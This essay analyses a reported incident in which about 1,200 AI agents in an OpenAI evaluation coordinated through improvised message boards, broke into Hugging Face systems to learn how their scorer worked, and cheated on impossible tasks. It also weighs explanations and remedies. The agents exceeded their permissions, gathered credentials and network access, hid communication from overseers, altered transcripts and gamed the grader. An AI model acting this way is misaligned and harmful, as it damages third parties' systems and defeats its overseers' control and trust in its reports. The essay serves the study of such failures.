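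Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered how to leave each other messages in a shared software store. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to parts of its production systems. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

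Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They soon found the correct answers another way, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks.

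An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

### Agents pursuing a score

The agents sought internet access, credentials and control over other computers, none of which they had been asked to obtain. The simplest explanation is that they were pursuing a passing score and gathered whatever might help them get it. This resembles the drive to acquire resources that Omohundro described.

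The agents showed much less interest in keeping themselves running. Some joined experiments that could end their own runs, to gain information for the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their computing budget left and pressed reluctant ones to keep their promises. This behavior is compatible with pursuing a score, because an agent that expects to fail has little to lose by stopping. One agent with a large remaining budget reasoned that its utility was probably near zero already. Another abandoned a risky experiment because it estimated the risk to its task at perhaps more than 20% and the chance of any benefit at below 5%.

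Agents shared discoveries that could not help them, which the score alone does not explain. OpenAI attributes this sharing to training, where its models learn to work together through an official messaging tool. In rare cases, agents in training also improvised ways to communicate without the tool and were rewarded for tasks they completed that way. Cheating became more common over the training runs behind the research model, and in at least one run, so did probing of computer systems outside the task.

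The agents' habit of using message boards survived the loss of their messages, which is another sign that training mattered. Agents had used boards since May, but on 6 July OpenAI replaced the software store, which erased the messages in it. Agents started new boards within two days, and the one that founded the main board apparently didn't know of any others. The research model had trained while agents were using the earlier boards, so it may have learned the habit then.

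No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to take part in the discussions.

Ambiguous instructions do not explain the attack well. The instructions allowed only one method, and many agents wrote that they were going beyond what was allowed. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking. Still, once an agent had found the board, messages from other agents may have worked like instructions.

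### Ideas that spread from agent to agent

Chassang's farming model treats whole agents as the things that get copied, but Chassang thinks selection here acted on *memes*, Richard Dawkins's term for ideas that people copy from one another as organisms copy genes. Successful techniques and visible progress persuaded more agents to adopt the same aims. The reports do not suggest that agents made full copies of themselves.

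In his best example, the agent that founded the main board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The notes included the false belief about the scorer. The second agent accepted it and began assigning work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with the second agent.

Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection fit these events fairly well. Agents posted different ideas, later agents copied them, and some ideas spread much further than others. For example, the first personal mailbox on the board never received a message, but other agents copied a later version. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of active agents to over 90% after one agent confirmed that a method worked.

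But agents may simply have used their own reasoning to choose ideas that looked useful. The theory of memes adds most to an explanation if ideas spread even when they do not help the agents that adopt them. The false belief about the scorer may be an example, since it led agents to spend days on unnecessary work. However, agents learned nothing about their scores until their runs ended, so a careful reasoner could have kept the same belief.

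Someone with the full archive could measure how much each idea helped the agents that adopted it and whether the most helpful ideas spread furthest. This was not among the seven questions that Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to answer.

### Remedies and what OpenAI changed

Each account of the incident supports different remedies, and OpenAI adopted some that fit each of them:

| What drove the agents | Remedies that follow | What OpenAI did |
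|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about how to get a passing score | Limit objectives and effort, and teach agents to report failure | Expanded training for honesty and against exploiting graders |
| Habits that training had rewarded | Change the rewards and stop using the affected lineage | Set thresholds for intervening in training, and shut down the research model and models derived from it |
| Ideas spreading between agents | Close unofficial channels, remove harmful messages and train agents to report them | Isolated agents more strictly, and expanded training for dealing with unverified messages |

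Utility indifference would probably have done little to prevent the attack, because the agents were not trying to avoid shutdown. The evidence better supports limiting the agents' effort, because participation rose with the amount of reasoning OpenAI allowed.

Chassang also warns about weak safeguards. Like Müller and colleagues, he compares the problem to antibiotic resistance, since an agent that repeatedly meets weak controls can learn to get around them and share what it has learned through files or messages. He therefore wants laboratories to detect such behaviour early and track down everything the agent has written. He also suggests keeping some capable models out of general use, so that other agents cannot adapt to them before people need them for monitoring.

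OpenAI's largest changes were to containment and monitoring, which are useful under any of these explanations. It restricted network access and greatly expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. But detection was not the only problem, because on 27 June a security tool had flagged earlier activity by agents in the same evaluation, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop it.

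### Why one incident cannot settle the matter

Nearly all of the 1,200 agents were copies of one model, so they provide much less evidence than 1,200 independent cases would. A different model given the same tasks might not have attacked anyone. OpenAI also changed many things at once, so a later drop in incidents would not show which cause had mattered most.

The outside investigation could not fill all the gaps. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators could not run the research model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. They found errors in its analysis and expected that others remained. About 7% of the transcripts contained small alterations the agents had made as experiments.

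A controlled experiment could separate the explanations better. Researchers could run the research model in a sealed environment, with and without a message board, on possible and impossible tasks. They could also compare versions from before and after the training in which agents used the boards. If the agents were reasoning about their scores, impossible tasks should lead to cheating even without a board. If training created the habit, later versions should cheat more on the same tasks. If ideas were the main cause, behaviour should depend on which messages the researchers first put on the board.

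OpenAI has made part of this comparison. Besides finding that probing increased during training, it built a test of how often models attack outside systems during the same evaluation. In preliminary results, the instructions and software it uses in its products reduced these attacks by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that an agent's instructions and surroundings matter a lot, but it doesn't establish whether they weaken the agent's reasons for attacking or only restrain a trained habit. OpenAI shut down the research model but kept it in restricted storage, so it could still run the other comparisons, though it would have to restart the model to do so.
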